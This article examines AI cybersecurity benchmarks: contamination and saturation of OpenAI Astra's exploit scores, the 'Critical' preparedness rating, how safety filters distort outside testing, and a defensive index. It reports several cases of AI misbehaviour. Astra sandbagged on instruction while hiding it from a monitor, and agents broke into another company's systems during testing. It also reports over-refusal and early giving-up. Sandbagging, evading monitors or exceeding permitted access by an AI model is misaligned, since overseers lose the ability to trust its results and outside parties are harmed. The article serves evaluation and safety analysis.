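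OpenAI had a concrete reason to suspect contamination, a problem that also affected the coding tests. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. ExploitBench gives credit for this because its software checks only what the model achieved, whereas ExploitGym's judge would have rejected it.

Astra's 100% and its 39.0% on OpenAI's internal test of 20 recent flaws measure different things, so the drop is not clear evidence of memorisation. The 100% counts the best of five attempts. The 39.0% measures how often Astra got code to run, and is apparently an average over 200 attempts, or ten per flaw, since Astra's 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% and 11.5% each equal a whole number of successes out of 200. With a 39.0% average, Astra's best-of-five score could be as low as 39%, if it always solved the same flaws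 and never the others, but would be about 92% if it had a 39% chance on every flaw. OpenAI could narrow down the cause of the drop by publishing the best-of-five score for the new test.

Twenty flaws are also too few for a precise estimate. The choice of flaws alone gives a standard error of up to 11 points, so Astra's true rate on flaws of this kind could be anywhere from about 18% to 60%. The test is better at showing improvement. Astra's lead over Sol's more favourable score of 11.5% is about 2.1 standard errors if we treat the results as independent, and a paired comparison would probably make the lead clearer. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have memorised.

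Other tests also suggest that the improvement is real:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench (internal) | Find and exploit flaws in 22 targets | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |

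The ExploitGym lead is about five standard errors. The SEC-Bench Pro lead, measured on 183 flaws, is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be luck. As with Mythos Preview, the evidence of progress is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

ExploitGym is closer to saturation than Astra's score of 42.4% suggests. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a model to run its own code. If the same is true of the version OpenAI used, Astra has solved between 61% and 71% of the tasks that can be solved. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI added partly because its programs had never been public, is even closer to saturation, since Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

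OpenAI's ExploitGym scores aren't comparable with those from May, because OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and limited how much text a model could produce instead of how long it could run. Incidents in 2026 also led labs to cut live internet access from tests, so models in older runs had resources that newer ones lack. In one incident, which OpenAI described, agents running ExploitGym broke into another company's systems.

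### Saturation and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI uses cybersecurity tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous abilities, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

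ExploitBench gives the model a description of a flaw and the developers' fix. A model that still can't exploit the flaw is unlikely to discover and exploit unknown ones by itself, so a low score helps to rule out the Critical level. A score of 100% no longer offers that reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the model is Critical, because exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Two models with perfect scores could also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In August, before the full assessment, OpenAI said that its preliminary results were strong enough that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra.

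A low score is reassuring only if the model tried its best. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 7 times and the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Wang and colleagues found that the newer model often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI does not report that Astra did this in the cybersecurity tests without being told to, but the result weakens the case for relying on low scores from future models.

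With ExploitBench saturated, OpenAI also had experts give Astra new problems. They supervised the model for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

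Irregular, an outside security company, got somewhat weaker results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successes used serious zero-days, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only a browser and an operating system in any detail. The rating therefore seems partly precautionary, which is sensible when underestimating a model could lead to a large attack. It may also serve as publicity, but it set OpenAI back, since the company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

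### Why outsiders struggle to check the scores

Anyone can download ExploitBench, but running it on the public version of Astra would not reproduce OpenAI's result. OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards. The released version refuses to write exploits, even to demonstrate that a flaw is real, so an outside test would mostly measure refusals.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with and without safety filters. It succeeded on 120 tasks with the filters off and on none with OpenAI's default filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. If a weaker model took over when the filters intervened, as happens in some Claude products, the score would reflect a mixture of models.

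Researchers can apply for versions with fewer restrictions, but the labs decide who gets them. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced abilities first, then expand access for defensive work. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic, and they published the full records of the public models' attempts but not Mythos Preview's. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors of the ExploitGym paper, which says that the academics designed the benchmark and its methods. These arrangements are much better than having no outside tests, but a tester who publishes an embarrassing result still has to ask the same company for access to its next model.

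The restrictions make sense because a version that anyone could use to check the scores would also be available to criminals. Labs could keep the restrictions and still make their claims easier to trust, for example by giving several independent testers guaranteed access before launch and letting them publish without approval.

### A defensive index

Artificial Analysis avoids part of the problem by testing defence. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index on 25 September with four partners: Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel. The index measures whether a model can find flaws in source code, confirm them and repair them without breaking the program. It never asks for a working exploit. It has three parts:

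| Test | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Find and repair a flaw in each of 120 private tasks |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | In a private set of tasks, find flaws that experts have confirmed in open-source code |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | University of California, Berkeley | Find, reproduce and repair flaws in 131 projects |

The third test comes from *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which covers 920 flaws from 139 projects. Artificial Analysis uses only one flaw per project, which makes the test smaller but prevents a few large projects from dominating the score, as Django does in SWE-bench Verified.

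The index also helps fill a gap that Epoch AI identified in June, when it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. However, DeepsecBench-AA compares a model's findings with a list of confirmed flaws, so a model may get no credit for finding a real flaw that the experts missed.

Safety filters can interrupt defensive work too, because reproducing a flaw resembles the first stage of an attack. Artificial Analysis shows these interruptions separately from successes in its main chart, so a security team can see whether a model scored poorly because it couldn't do the work or because its developer's filters stopped it.

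IBM and NVIDIA advised on what the index should cover, and both develop AI models, so they have some interest in its rankings. Vercel and Collinear AI know the private tasks they contributed. The index is most useful to companies choosing a model to protect their own software. It can't confirm Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about exploitation, because a model could be excellent at repairing flaws and still be unable to attack a well-protected browser.
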